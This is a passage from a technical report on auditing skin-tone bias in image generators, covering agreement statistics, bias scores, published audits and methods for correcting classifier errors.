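The paper's text gives Fleiss' kappa as 0.934, which would be almost perfect agreement. But its table lists 0.934 as the observed agreement, after partial credit for near misses and before any correction for chance. Fleiss' kappa in the same table is 0.252. Gwet's AC2 starts from the same 0.934 but assumes a much lower level of chance agreement:

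- Fleiss' kappa: (0.934 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.912) ≈ 0.25
- Gwet's AC2: (0.934 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.73

These figures use ordinal weights, another way of giving partial credit. With quadratic weights, observed agreement is 0.959, Fleiss' kappa is 0.270 and AC2 is 0.791. Even an observed agreement as high as 0.959 corresponds to a typical error (root mean square) of about two tones on the full eleven-tone scale.

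Gwet's correction addresses a weakness of kappa, which can be low even when raters usually agree if one category is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label 100 faces as light or dark. They agree that 85 are light and 5 are dark, disagree about the other 10, and each call 90 faces light in total. Their observed agreement is 0.90. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44.

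AC1, the version of Gwet's statistic without partial credit, calculates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula as

Σ π(1 − π) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of categories and π is the average share of labels in each. For the 100 faces this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.88. Kappa looks harsh if one considers that the two people agreed on 90 faces. It looks fairer if one considers that each called ten faces dark and they agreed on only five of them.

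The choice between kappa and AC1 also changes measured agreement on real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters' diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

A skin-tone classifier can have a high AC2 even if it cannot distinguish between faces. Suppose people label a third of the faces 4, a third 5 and a third 6 on an eleven-tone scale, and a program labels every face 5. Its errors never exceed one tone, so its observed agreement with quadratic weights is above 0.99. AC2 is 0.99 because these errors are small compared with the whole scale, while kappa is zero because the program gives every face the same label.

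Verbal labels make the comparison harder to interpret. Rejón uses a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) add in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

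Rejón also adopts a stricter rule of discarding data with agreement below 0.667 and drawing only tentative conclusions from agreement below 0.800. Even AC2, the most favourable of the chance-corrected statistics, stays in the tentative range, and all the kappas fall far below that range.

### Ranking groups and labelling faces

Rejón concludes that CASCo and the coders agree little on exact tones but substantially on which faces are lighter and which are darker, and that CASCo is therefore a valid substitute for human coders in Mexico. Rejón still recommends adding human ratings whenever possible. A correlation of 0.491 seems too weak to call substantial, but it clearly shows some agreement.

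CASCo may be accurate enough to rank large groups by average skin tone. If its errors were random and typically two tones in size, the average for 500 faces would have a random error of only about 0.09 tones. A one-tone difference between two groups of this size would be easy to detect, and a constant shift would affect both groups equally and cancel out. But the comparison is reliable only if the errors do not depend on the group. They would if, for example, a generator used harsher shadows for prisoners than for doctors.

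The results do not support using CASCo to label individual faces. Its label matched the coders' rounded average in about one in 19 portraits, and a typical error of two tones could easily put a face on the wrong side of a cut-off. CASCo would probably do worse on generated images, since few audits use images with lighting and backgrounds as uniform as in these portraits.

The test may somewhat understate CASCo's agreement with human coders. If the legislators' skin tones vary less than those of the general population, both kappa and the correlation would be lower than on a more varied set of faces. Rejón does not report how well the coders agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether CASCo would pass the test that Groh's team proposed. The individual ratings are public, so other researchers could check.

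It is also unclear whether CASCo or the coders were wrong when they disagreed. Rejón attributes the differences to features other than skin colour, such as hair, lips and clothing, that influence people but not the software. But some of the differences must come from CASCo's errors, such as treating a shadow as skin colour. The portraits are also a weak test of how social status affects ratings, because all of them show national legislators, mostly in formal dress. Wealth varied much more in the survey of 7,000 Mexicans, and there it did affect how dark people looked to interviewers.

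## Turning labels into a measure of bias

An auditor has to choose how to calculate bias from skin-tone labels, and two reasonable calculations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same images. Wan and colleagues found no standard calculation among the papers they reviewed.

### Five scores for the same images

Suppose a generator produces 100 portraits of "a doctor" and 100 of "a cleaner", and a classifier sorts them into three skin-tone groups without error. In the auditor's country, 60% of people have light skin, 30% medium and 10% dark. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group has the same lightness (L*).

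| | Light (L* 70) | Medium (L* 55) | Dark (L* 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| "A cleaner" | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Both prompts together | 70 | 60 | 70 |

One common score is the average deviation from equal shares. If *pᵢ* is the share of images in group *i* and *K* is the number of groups, the score is

(1/K) × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

For the doctors, this is (0.27 + 0.03 + 0.23) / 3 = 0.18. The cleaners also score 0.18, because the formula does not depend on which group is largest. With three groups, the worst possible score is 0.44, which occurs when everyone falls into the same group.

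Total variation distance compares the shares with those of a reference population, *rᵢ*:

½ × Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

The distance is the smallest share of images that would have to move to another group for the set to match the reference population. It is 0 for the images of doctors, which already match the population exactly, and 0.5 for the images of cleaners.

Entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the groups. Dividing it by ln K gives a scale from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (equal shares):

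−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

Both prompts score 0.82.

Disparate impact comes from US employment law, where regulators compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. Under their four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. An auditor can apply this to images by treating "doctor" as the favourable outcome:

P(doctor | dark skin) / P(doctor | light skin)

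Of the 70 dark-skinned people, 10 are doctors (14%). Of the 70 light-skinned people, 60 are (86%). The ratio is 0.17, far below 0.8.

The difference in mean lightness can be calculated without sorting skin tones into groups. The doctors have an average L* of 62.5 and the cleaners 47.5, a difference of 15 points.

| Score | Doctors | Cleaners | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from equal shares (0 is equal) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
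| Distance from the population (0 is a match) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (1 is equal) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.998 |

The ratio of 0.17 and the 15-point difference in lightness both show a strong stereotype about who is a doctor and who is a cleaner. An auditor who pools all 200 images and measures entropy will miss it and conclude that the generator is almost perfectly balanced, while one who compares the doctors with the population will find no bias at all.

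The results reverse for a generator that gives every doctor and every cleaner light skin. The difference in mean lightness between the two jobs is zero, which indicates no bias, but zero entropy and the maximum deviation from equal shares both show that one group is missing. Disparate impact is undefined because the images contain no dark-skinned people. An audit that covers both stereotyped association and under-representation therefore needs at least two scores.

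Disparate impact also depends on how many images auditors choose to generate for each prompt. With 900 doctors and 100 cleaners in the same proportions as before, the ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.61, although the generator has not changed. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the odds of being a doctor for dark-skinned people (10 to 60) by the odds for light-skinned people (60 to 10), which gives 0.03 however many images there are for each prompt.

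With only two groups, total variation distance is the difference between one group's share in each of the two distributions. In Bloomberg's generated images of fast-food workers, 70% had darker skin. That would be 0.4 away from a workforce that is 30% people of colour, but only if race and skin tone were interchangeable. *Ethical-Lens* (2024) scores generated images using twice the total variation distance from equal shares, though for gender, race and age rather than skin tone.

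Total variation distance also treats all groups as equally far apart. If the cleaners were 10% light, 80% medium and 10% dark, their distance from the population would still be 0.5, even though the generator would have moved people by one step instead of two. *DebiasPI* (2025), which compares generated Monk tones with a desired distribution, therefore also uses the earth mover's distance. This measure multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so the original cleaners score 1.0 and the mostly medium ones 0.5.

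### Early benchmarks

*DALL-Eval*, one of the first automated benchmarks to score skin-tone bias, measured how far the skin tones in generated images deviated from equal shares of the ten Monk tones. Its 252 prompts paired each of 83 professions with "a person", "a man" and "a woman", and included three prompts without a profession. The researchers generated nine images for each prompt.

With ten tones, the score reaches its maximum of 0.18 if every face has the same tone, and is 0.16 if the faces divide equally between two tones. Stable Diffusion scored 0.170, Karlo 0.171 and minDALL-E 0.169, all close to the maximum. But the classifier labelled almost every face 5 or 6, which would produce a high score whatever skin tones the images showed.

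Small samples also raise this kind of score. If a generator chose each of the ten tones with equal probability, nine images could not cover all ten, and the expected score would be about 0.08 instead of 0. Even with all 27 images for a profession, it would be about 0.05. An auditor should therefore compare a score with the one expected from such a generator for the same number of images.

The other early benchmark was HEIM. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) used HEIM to compare 26 generators on 12 aspects, from image quality to bias. The prompts for bias named occupations, personal descriptions and mental disorders. They summarized the results as a win rate for each generator, the probability that it does better than another generator picked at random. Jin and colleagues later found HEIM's skin-tone classifier to be inaccurate.

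| Generator | Win rate, skin tone | Win rate, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Openjourney v2 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| minDALL-E | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

DALL-E 2 did well on skin tone and badly on gender, so a single overall bias score would have hidden a large difference. A win rate also only ranks generators against each other. The best of 26 heavily biased generators would have a win rate of 1, and adding a competitor can change any generator's rate. DALL-E 2 beat about three quarters of its competitors on skin tone, yet Lee and colleagues illustrate "clear gender and skin tone bias" with a set of its images that all show women of similar skin tone.

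minDALL-E had less measured skin-tone bias than Stable Diffusion v1.4 in both benchmarks. In *DALL-Eval* the difference was only 0.001, which a ranking would have presented as a clear win. minDALL-E was also among the worst generators in HEIM at drawing what the prompt asked for, and Lee and colleagues note that the less biased models may do worse on such measures. A generator that mostly disregards the word "doctor" has less opportunity to stereotype doctors.

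### Stigmatised identities in three versions of Stable Diffusion

Wilson and colleagues measured colour directly instead of using categories. They took their 93 stigmatised identities from an existing list in psychology and put each into the same prompt for a front-facing colour photo with a neutral background in daylight. A control prompt used "a person" with no further description. Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and XL together generated about 14,000 images.

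A neural network located the skin, and the researchers excluded images where skin covered less than 10% of the picture. They grouped the skin's colours, averaged the three largest groups, and recorded the lightness L* and the hue angle (a lower angle means redder skin).

For the stigmatised identities, average L* fell from 66.5 in v1.5 to 57.5 in XL, which the researchers report as 13.53% darker. The hue angle rose from 41.7° to 51.6°, which they describe as 23.76% less red. They regard both changes as harmful, citing research that found people with darker or yellower skin face more discrimination.

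These percentages compare XL with the oldest version. Most of the darkening had already happened in v2.1, whose average L* was 59.6. The percentages also depend on the unit. A fall of nine points is 13.5% of L* but corresponds to about 29% less light reflected from the skin. The changes in points and degrees are easier to compare across studies.

The control prompt matters more for the conclusion because its faces darkened almost as much as those of the stigmatised identities. The table shows some of the groups. Variety is the average colour difference (ΔE) between each face and the average face for its prompt.

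| Prompts | L*, v1.5 | L*, v2.1 | L*, XL | Variety, v1.5 | Variety, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma (control) | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| All stigmatised identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Disability | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| "Working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

People with stigmatised identities were on average slightly lighter than the control in v2.1 and less than one point darker in XL. In XL they were also redder than the control, which by the researchers' reasoning should mean less stigma. Most of the darkening was a change in how the model drew everyone, so it does not show that Stable Diffusion came to associate stigma in general with dark skin.

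Some identities do show a strong association. People described as working class or poor were about 6 points darker than the control in v1.5 and 20 points darker in XL. The result comes from a single prompt with at most 50 usable images, but the difference is too large to be chance. The seven racial and ethnic identities, which include Black, South Asian and Native American, went from 5 to 9 points darker than the control. People with disabilities were lighter than the control in every version, which helps explain why the average over all 93 identities hides these gaps.

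A difference in means also reveals nothing about variety. If one prompt produced only medium skin and another produced half light and half dark, their average lightness could be identical. Wilson and colleagues therefore calculated, for each prompt with *n* images,

(1/n) × Σ ΔE(cᵢ, c̄)

where *cᵢ* is the skin colour in image *i* and *c̄* is the average colour for the prompt. The result for stigmatised identities fell by almost half between v1.5 and XL. About two thirds of the XL images had a difference below 5, compared with about 30% in the older versions.

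The researchers treat a difference below 5 as hard to notice. That threshold applies to two colours seen together, but this formula compares each face with an average that nobody sees. Two faces that each differ from the average by 4, in opposite directions, differ from each other by about 8. Viewers would probably notice more variety than the threshold suggests, but the decline between versions is still large.

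It is less clear that the model depicts stigmatised people more uniformly than others. In XL, 64.82% of the images of stigmatised people were closer to their prompt's average than the control images were on average. (The abstract gives 60.29%, which is the figure for v2.1 in the body of the paper.) But a few unusual faces can raise an average distance, so more than half of the images might fall below it even if the two groups were equally varied. The two groups' average distances, 4.6 and 4.8, are nearly the same.

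The abstract also describes skin tones as more uniform for racial and ethnic identities than for others. This fits the results for v1.5, where only one group of identities had less variety. In XL, skin tones for racial and ethnic identities varied slightly more than those for both the control and the average stigmatised identity. Skin tones did become less varied in XL, but this happened for almost every kind of person the researchers asked for.

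### One portrait per prompt

Ding and colleagues combine the images for each prompt into a single portrait before they measure anything. Each pixel in the portrait is a median, so the portrait mainly reflects what most of the faces look like. In the example of the doctors and cleaners, the composite doctor would have light skin and the composite cleaner dark skin.

A generator that draws 100 light-skinned doctors could produce the same composite portrait as one that draws 51 light-skinned and 49 dark-skinned doctors. Real faces vary within each group, so the two portraits would differ a little in practice, but they could easily get the same Monk label.

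Merging the faces also makes the link between identity and skin tone look stronger. In the example, the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in lightness among the 200 individual faces, since doctors also differ from each other, as do cleaners. It accounts for 100% of the variance between the two composites, because each occupation has only one. The 59% that Ding and colleagues report for their five identity groups is also based on variation among 40 portraits, so the figure for individual faces would probably be lower.

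Excluding images can also skew the composite. The software rejects images if it finds no face or the head is turned or tilted too far, and the researchers removed clip art from the "receptionist" images. If a generator draws distorted faces more often for dark-skinned people, the filter will make the composite lighter. Ding and colleagues mention this risk, which an auditor could check by labelling the rejected images.

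People can understand the portraits more quickly than a table. In an experiment with 291 Americans, some participants saw the 40 portraits and others saw a table with each prompt's gender shares and average Monk tone. Both groups recognised the biases about equally well, but the portrait group took 56 seconds and the table group took 83. To make the table, the researchers had labelled every face separately, so they could have published the spread for each prompt alongside its portrait.

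### Choosing what to compare with

To measure bias as distance from a reference, an auditor must decide what the images should look like, or at least what would be informative to compare them with. Equal shares for each skin-tone group are simple and require no data. With workforce statistics, the auditor can check whether a generator exaggerates an existing inequality. A national population is more relevant if the concern is that some people rarely see anyone like themselves, while a world population suits a product with users everywhere.

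These references can give very different results. If 80% of a country's doctors had light skin, a generator that gave light skin to 60% of the doctors it drew would be less unequal than the profession and would match the population in the example, but it would still be far from equal shares. Official statistics also usually count race or ethnicity instead of skin tone.

Equal shares are not a fully neutral standard, because they depend on how the scale divides skin tones. Six of the eleven PERLA colours count as "dark" by the individual typology angle, so a generator with equal shares on PERLA would have about 55% of its faces in the "dark" category, instead of the 20% expected from equal shares across that measure's five categories.

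Equal shares also make no sense for some prompts. Wan and colleagues warn that aiming for them in every prompt can produce inaccurate and offensive images, and give Google's Gemini as an example. Google suspended image generation in the chatbot after it drew German soldiers from 1943 with dark skin.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the reference. The user enters a target, and the language model GPT-4o looks up the relevant statistics and gives its sources and confidence. In one example for doctors, GPT-4o returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The program then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among the prompts in those proportions.

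If GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, the program aims for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick types. Nizam and Davis deliberately use equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime" too. Arrest records exist, but they partly reflect how the police work, so Nizam and Davis argue that they are a poor standard for what a suspect should look like. The same objection applies to many workforce statistics, since past discrimination affects who becomes a doctor. Nizam and Davis aim to make the choice of target visible so that others can dispute it, not to settle which target is right.

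They measure how well the images match a target with

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where *qᵢ* is the target share. Squaring gives large deviations more weight than many small ones. For the doctors and cleaners in the example, the score against equal shares is 0.13 in both cases.

Nizam and Davis used the generator Realistic Vision v5.1 to produce 50 images for each of 30 occupations. Without intervention, fewer than 2% of the people shown in high-status jobs had one of the two darkest Fitzpatrick types, compared with over 48% in low-status jobs. Both groups deviated from equal shares, in opposite directions. The researchers did not calculate disparate impact, but their figures imply a ratio below 0.06 if a high-status job counts as the favourable outcome.

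A generator can score well on one group of jobs and still be biased overall. SDXL Turbo scored 0.019 for low-status jobs, which is close to equal shares, but 0.313 for high-status jobs. An auditor who tested only janitors and farm workers would have concluded that the generator was diverse. Comparing those jobs with doctors and judges shows that this diversity is largely missing from prestigious jobs.

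With a target of equal shares, the average score for Realistic Vision improved from 0.129 to 0.030. Two earlier methods for diversifying images, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made it worse (0.378 and 0.335) by producing mostly dark-skinned people. Under EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-status jobs had dark skin, and the score for these jobs rose from 0.179 to 0.305. Readers can't tell from those two scores that the people in the images had gone from mostly light-skinned to mostly dark-skinned, so auditors should publish the skin-tone shares along with any score of this kind.

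Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. At least 69% of the people in high-status jobs had light skin and few had dark skin, so the original score should have been at least 0.22, not 0.179. For DALL-E 2, the reported percentage improvements do not match the scores beside them. The overall direction of the results is probably right, but their exact size is uncertain.

The target and the measurement also use different categories. For occupations, "equal shares" in this system means equal numbers of prompts for each racial or ethnic group. The score measures whether skin tones appear in equal shares, so meeting the target exactly would not guarantee a perfect score.

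The researchers asked for images of people in high-status jobs, with 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people. Of the 50 images, 43 had the darkest Fitzpatrick type, and none had either of the two next-darkest types. The generator followed the racial target fairly closely, but it seems to have done so by giving almost every Black person the same very dark skin. An auditor who only checked the racial shares would have missed this lack of variation in skin tone.

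### What developers publish

Developers can test their own generators with any prompts they like. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the image generator built into ChatGPT, gives skin-tone results for that model and its predecessor, DALL-E 3. OpenAI used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", which leave appearance open. These are the results for images of individuals:

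| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 59% |
| Medium | 10% | 29% |
| Dark | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy (1 is equal) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

This is a large improvement, although very dark skin was still missing from the rounded results. The last row is easier to improve than it looks, because OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt and counted a prompt as varied if at least one image differed from the most common tone. If each image had an 85% chance of showing its prompt's most common tone, about 96% of prompts would still count as varied.

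Entropy is more demanding, but as with the doctors and cleaners, it does not depend on which tones are common for which prompts. GPT-4o's published figures suggest that skin tone did vary with the prompt. Calculating entropy directly from the overall shares gives 0.67, but the report gives 0.50. OpenAI appears to have calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, which gives a lower number when different prompts produce different skin tones. Using only 20 images per prompt would explain perhaps 0.05 of the 0.17 gap. The report does not break the results down by occupation, so readers cannot tell whether the doctors were lighter than the janitors.

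OpenAI writes that its data does not imply a single "correct" balance, and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. In the long term, it aims to adapt details that the prompt leaves unspecified to the user's location, which would replace one worldwide reference with many local ones. In practice, it treats higher entropy as progress, and entropy is highest when all categories have equal shares. To check for overcorrection, it also tested prompts whose historical or other context implies a particular appearance, such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o gave the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL-E 3 92%.

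OpenAI's more recent reports, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), give no figures on skin tone or demographic representation. They focus on how often the system produces images that break its rules, for example on violence or hate. A generator that drew only light-skinned doctors could get a perfect score on such tests, because no single portrait of a doctor breaks a rule.

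Outside audits can supply some of the missing figures. Balestri's audit allows a direct comparison of OpenAI's and Google's generators, but its neutral prompts show only the skin tones each generator produces by default, not whether skin tone changes with occupation or status.

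## How classification errors change the measured bias

The scores for the doctors and cleaners were calculated as if the classifier made no mistakes. Real classifiers make some, and even an accurate one can nearly double the measured share of darker faces or create a gap between two prompts where none exists.

### From the true share to the measured share

Suppose a classifier sorts faces into lighter and darker. Let *p* be the true share of darker faces, *s* the share of darker faces that it labels darker, and *f* the share of lighter faces that it wrongly labels darker. The measured share of darker faces is then

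m = sp + f(1 − p)

A classifier with s = 0.85 and f = 0.10 labels 85% of darker faces and 10% of lighter faces as darker. If 100 of 1,000 images show darker skin, it labels 85 of those faces and 90 of the 900 lighter ones as darker. The audit then reports 17.5% darker faces instead of 10%, even though about 90% of the labels are correct. If half of the faces are darker, the same classifier reports 47.5%, which is nearly right.

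The two kinds of error cancel out when p = f / (f + 1 − s), which is 40% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade other models' answers. The measured share is too high below the threshold and too low above it. If a generator never drew darker skin, the measured share would still be 10%, so the audit would not reveal that the group was missing entirely.

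Classification errors shrink the measured difference between two prompts if *s* and *f* are the same for both, because the formula multiplies the true difference by *s* − *f*, which is 0.75 here. A true gap of 40 points, between 10% and 50%, becomes a measured gap of 30 points, so stereotypes look weaker than they are.

### Correcting the share

Solving the formula for *p* gives the correction:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

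For the measured 17.5%, the formula gives (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.10, the true share. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way and notes that it requires *s* and *f* to differ. If they are equal, the classifier calls the same share of faces darker whatever the images show, so no calculation can recover *p*.

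The correction is unstable when *s* and *f* are close. With *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.45, the measured share *m* can only range from 45% to 55%, so an error of two points in *m* becomes an error of 20 points in *p*. The correction also gives a negative share, which is impossible, whenever *m* is below *f* (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). Researchers usually replace a negative result with zero, but a clearly negative one is a warning that the error rates probably don't apply to these images.

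Auditors have to estimate *s* and *f* from faces that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If *n* is the number of images in the audit, and people have labelled *a* darker and *b* lighter faces to test the classifier, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

[m(1 − m)/n + p²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/b] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 images in the audit and 100 lighter and 100 darker faces labelled by hand, the corrected 10% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Generating unlimited images would only reduce this to 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from *f*. Labelling 180 lighter and 20 darker faces instead would reduce it to about 6.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find the best split.

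An auditor could also skip the classifier and label 200 random images from the audit by hand. For a true share of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 points, half that of the corrected estimate (assuming the human labels are right). Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same in one of their tests, where none of the seven AI judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier task. For skin tone, the correction is most useful when a single set of labelled faces can be used for dozens of prompts, but this only works if the classifier makes the same errors on all of them.

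### More than two skin tones

With more than two categories, a confusion matrix takes the place of *s* and *f*. Each column describes the faces of one true tone and gives the share of them that receive each label. Multiplying this matrix *C* by the list of true shares gives the measured shares, so the correction multiplies the measured shares by the inverse of the matrix:

m = Cp, so p = C⁻¹m

Suppose a classifier labels light and dark faces correctly 85% of the time and otherwise calls them medium. It labels medium faces correctly 70% of the time and splits the rest equally between light and dark. It would classify the doctors in the earlier example, who were 60% light, 30% medium and 10% dark, as 55.5% light, 31.5% medium and 13% dark. Their measured total variation distance from the population would rise from zero to 0.045.

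On a ten-tone scale, the inverse of the confusion matrix can be very unstable because neighbouring tones receive similar labels. Consider a hypothetical classifier that gives the right Monk tone 40% of the time and each neighbouring tone 30% of the time, except at the two ends of the scale, where it is right 70% of the time. It is never wrong by more than one tone, and its exact accuracy of 46% would slightly beat SkinToneNet's. Yet the inverse of its confusion matrix can magnify some sampling errors by a factor of about 21. Auditors who want to correct their results should use two or three broad groups.

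### A gap that does not exist

Suppose that 30% of the faces from each of two prompts have darker skin, but one prompt tends to produce bright scenes and the other dim ones, where the classifier is more likely to label any face as darker.

| | Bright scenes | Dim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| True share of darker faces | 30% | 30% |
| Darker faces recognised (*s*) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Lighter faces labelled darker (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
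| Measured share | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 20% | 40% |
| Corrected with each prompt's own rates | 30% | 30% |

An auditor would find a gap of 15 points and might well conclude that the generator associates the second prompt with darker skin. The margin of error for this gap is about 13 points with 100 images per prompt and 1.3 points with 10,000. Adding images makes the false result look more certain because it reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

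The same errors can hide a real gap between the prompts. If 50% of the faces generated from the prompt with bright scenes had darker skin, the measured share would also be 42.5%, and the two prompts would appear equal.

Correcting the results for both prompts with the average error rates (s = 0.875 and f = 0.125) widens the false gap from 15 points to 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes this problem for AI judges that compare two language models. In one test on biology questions, a judge's s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler also reports a case where a correction with shared error rates ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

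Fiedler recommends checking whether *s* − *f* is the same for both sides of a comparison, but adds that this is not enough to justify using the same rates for both. In the lighting example, the difference is 0.75 in both kinds of scene, so the check would pass even though the rates differ. Auditors need to compare *s* and *f* separately across the two sides.

Both rates also depend on how close the faces' skin tones are to the cut-off between lighter and darker. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of faces with Monk tone 6 as darker, and 95% of those with tones 7 to 10. On a test set with equal numbers of these five tones, *s* is 0.90. For a generator whose darker faces all have tone 6, *s* is 0.70. An error rate measured on a varied test set can therefore be wrong for a generator that produces a narrow range of skin tones, even if the lighting is identical.

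### CLEAM

The best test of this correction on generated faces covers gender and hair colour, and appears in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023). The paper's method, Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), classifies 30 batches of 400 images, averages the measured shares and applies the two-class formula above. It uses the variation between batches to calculate a confidence interval.

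To find the true shares, Teo and colleagues had four people label each image and used the majority's answer. They collected about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. The table shows some of the results.

| Generator and attribute | Classifier | True share | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, women | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
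| StyleGAN2, women | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleSwin, black hair | ResNet-34 | 66.8% | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), women | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

ResNet-18 classified gender with an average accuracy of 97%, but the share it measured was 3.2 percentage points too low. Teo and colleagues express errors as a percentage of the true share, which makes this one 4.98%. The errors ranged from 4.98% to 17.13% for StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and from 1.49% to 9.14% for Stable Diffusion. CLEAM reduced all of them to below 2%. A few of the published corrected values differ by up to a point from what the formula gives with the published error rates, but these differences are much smaller than the improvement.

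CLEAM's confidence intervals are less convincing. They leave out the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates, which the method treats as exactly known. Five of the 16 published 95% intervals for StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin miss the true share, when about one would be expected to.

Even a poor classifier can look accurate on balanced images. In another test, the researchers mixed photographs in known proportions and used a classifier that was right about 88% of the time for both black and other hair. When half of the people had black hair, the classifier measured exactly 50%, but when 90% did, it measured only 80%. An auditor who checks a classifier only on a balanced set could easily conclude that it needs no correction.

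Teo and colleagues also question earlier research on making generators fairer, because some of the reported improvements (0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%) are smaller than the smallest error they found for StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since an error that affects the original and the fairer generator in the same way mostly cancels out. When the researchers re-examined one of these methods, the share of the larger gender group fell from 72.7% to 68.0% without the correction and from 73.8% to 69.0% with it. The correction raised both figures by about a point but barely changed the improvement.

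CLEAM uses error rates measured on photographs, which were usually within one or two percentage points of the rates on the generated faces. This was a favourable test because StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits as the classifiers. Skin-tone classifiers may not transfer as well, since the one in the study of dermatology patients did worse on generated faces than on photographs. Teo and colleagues also give the confusion-matrix version of the correction, but had no labelled data to test it on.

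### Seven gender classifiers on the same images

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* that discarding images can matter more than mislabelling them. They had three generators each produce 20 images for each of 100 prompts, and two people labelled all 6,000. The annotators could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images, usually because the picture showed several people, nobody, or a person without a visible face.

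For each prompt, the bias score is the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their total. The researchers averaged this over all prompts and compared the scores from seven automated tools with the score from the human labels. Three of the tools illustrate the problem:

| Tool | Correct labels | Clear images kept | Unclear images discarded | Error in the bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
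| CLIP-Prob | 98.2% | 19.1% | 98.1% | +8.8% to +27.0% |
| FairFace | 95.8% | 98.4% | 71.6% | −5.6% to +1.5% |
| CLIP | 95.5% | 100% | 0% | −8.8% to −4.0% |

CLIP-Prob had the least accurate bias scores even though its labels were the most accurate. It keeps an image only if the vision-language model CLIP assigns a probability of at least 90% to one gender for the person shown. This threshold removed four fifths of the clear images. As a result, CLIP-Prob ranked Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the least biased of the three generators, as the second most biased.

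Some of the overestimate probably comes from chance. If CLIP-Prob keeps about four of a prompt's 20 images, even a generator that draws men and women with equal probability would have an expected score of 0.375, compared with 0.18 for all 20. The filter may also favour people who look stereotypically male or female. A skin-tone audit that keeps only high-confidence labels could have both problems, and would probably discard many of the medium tones.

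An accurate overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. The tool MiVOLO came within 3% of the true score for every generator, closer than FairFace overall, but its average error for individual prompts was larger. It labelled 99% of men correctly but only 81% of women. Lyu and colleagues then built a tool that detects faces, excludes pictures with several prominent people and uses CLIP to assign the label. Its scores were within 1.3% of the true scores, but they designed it after studying the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on others.

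### Missing faces

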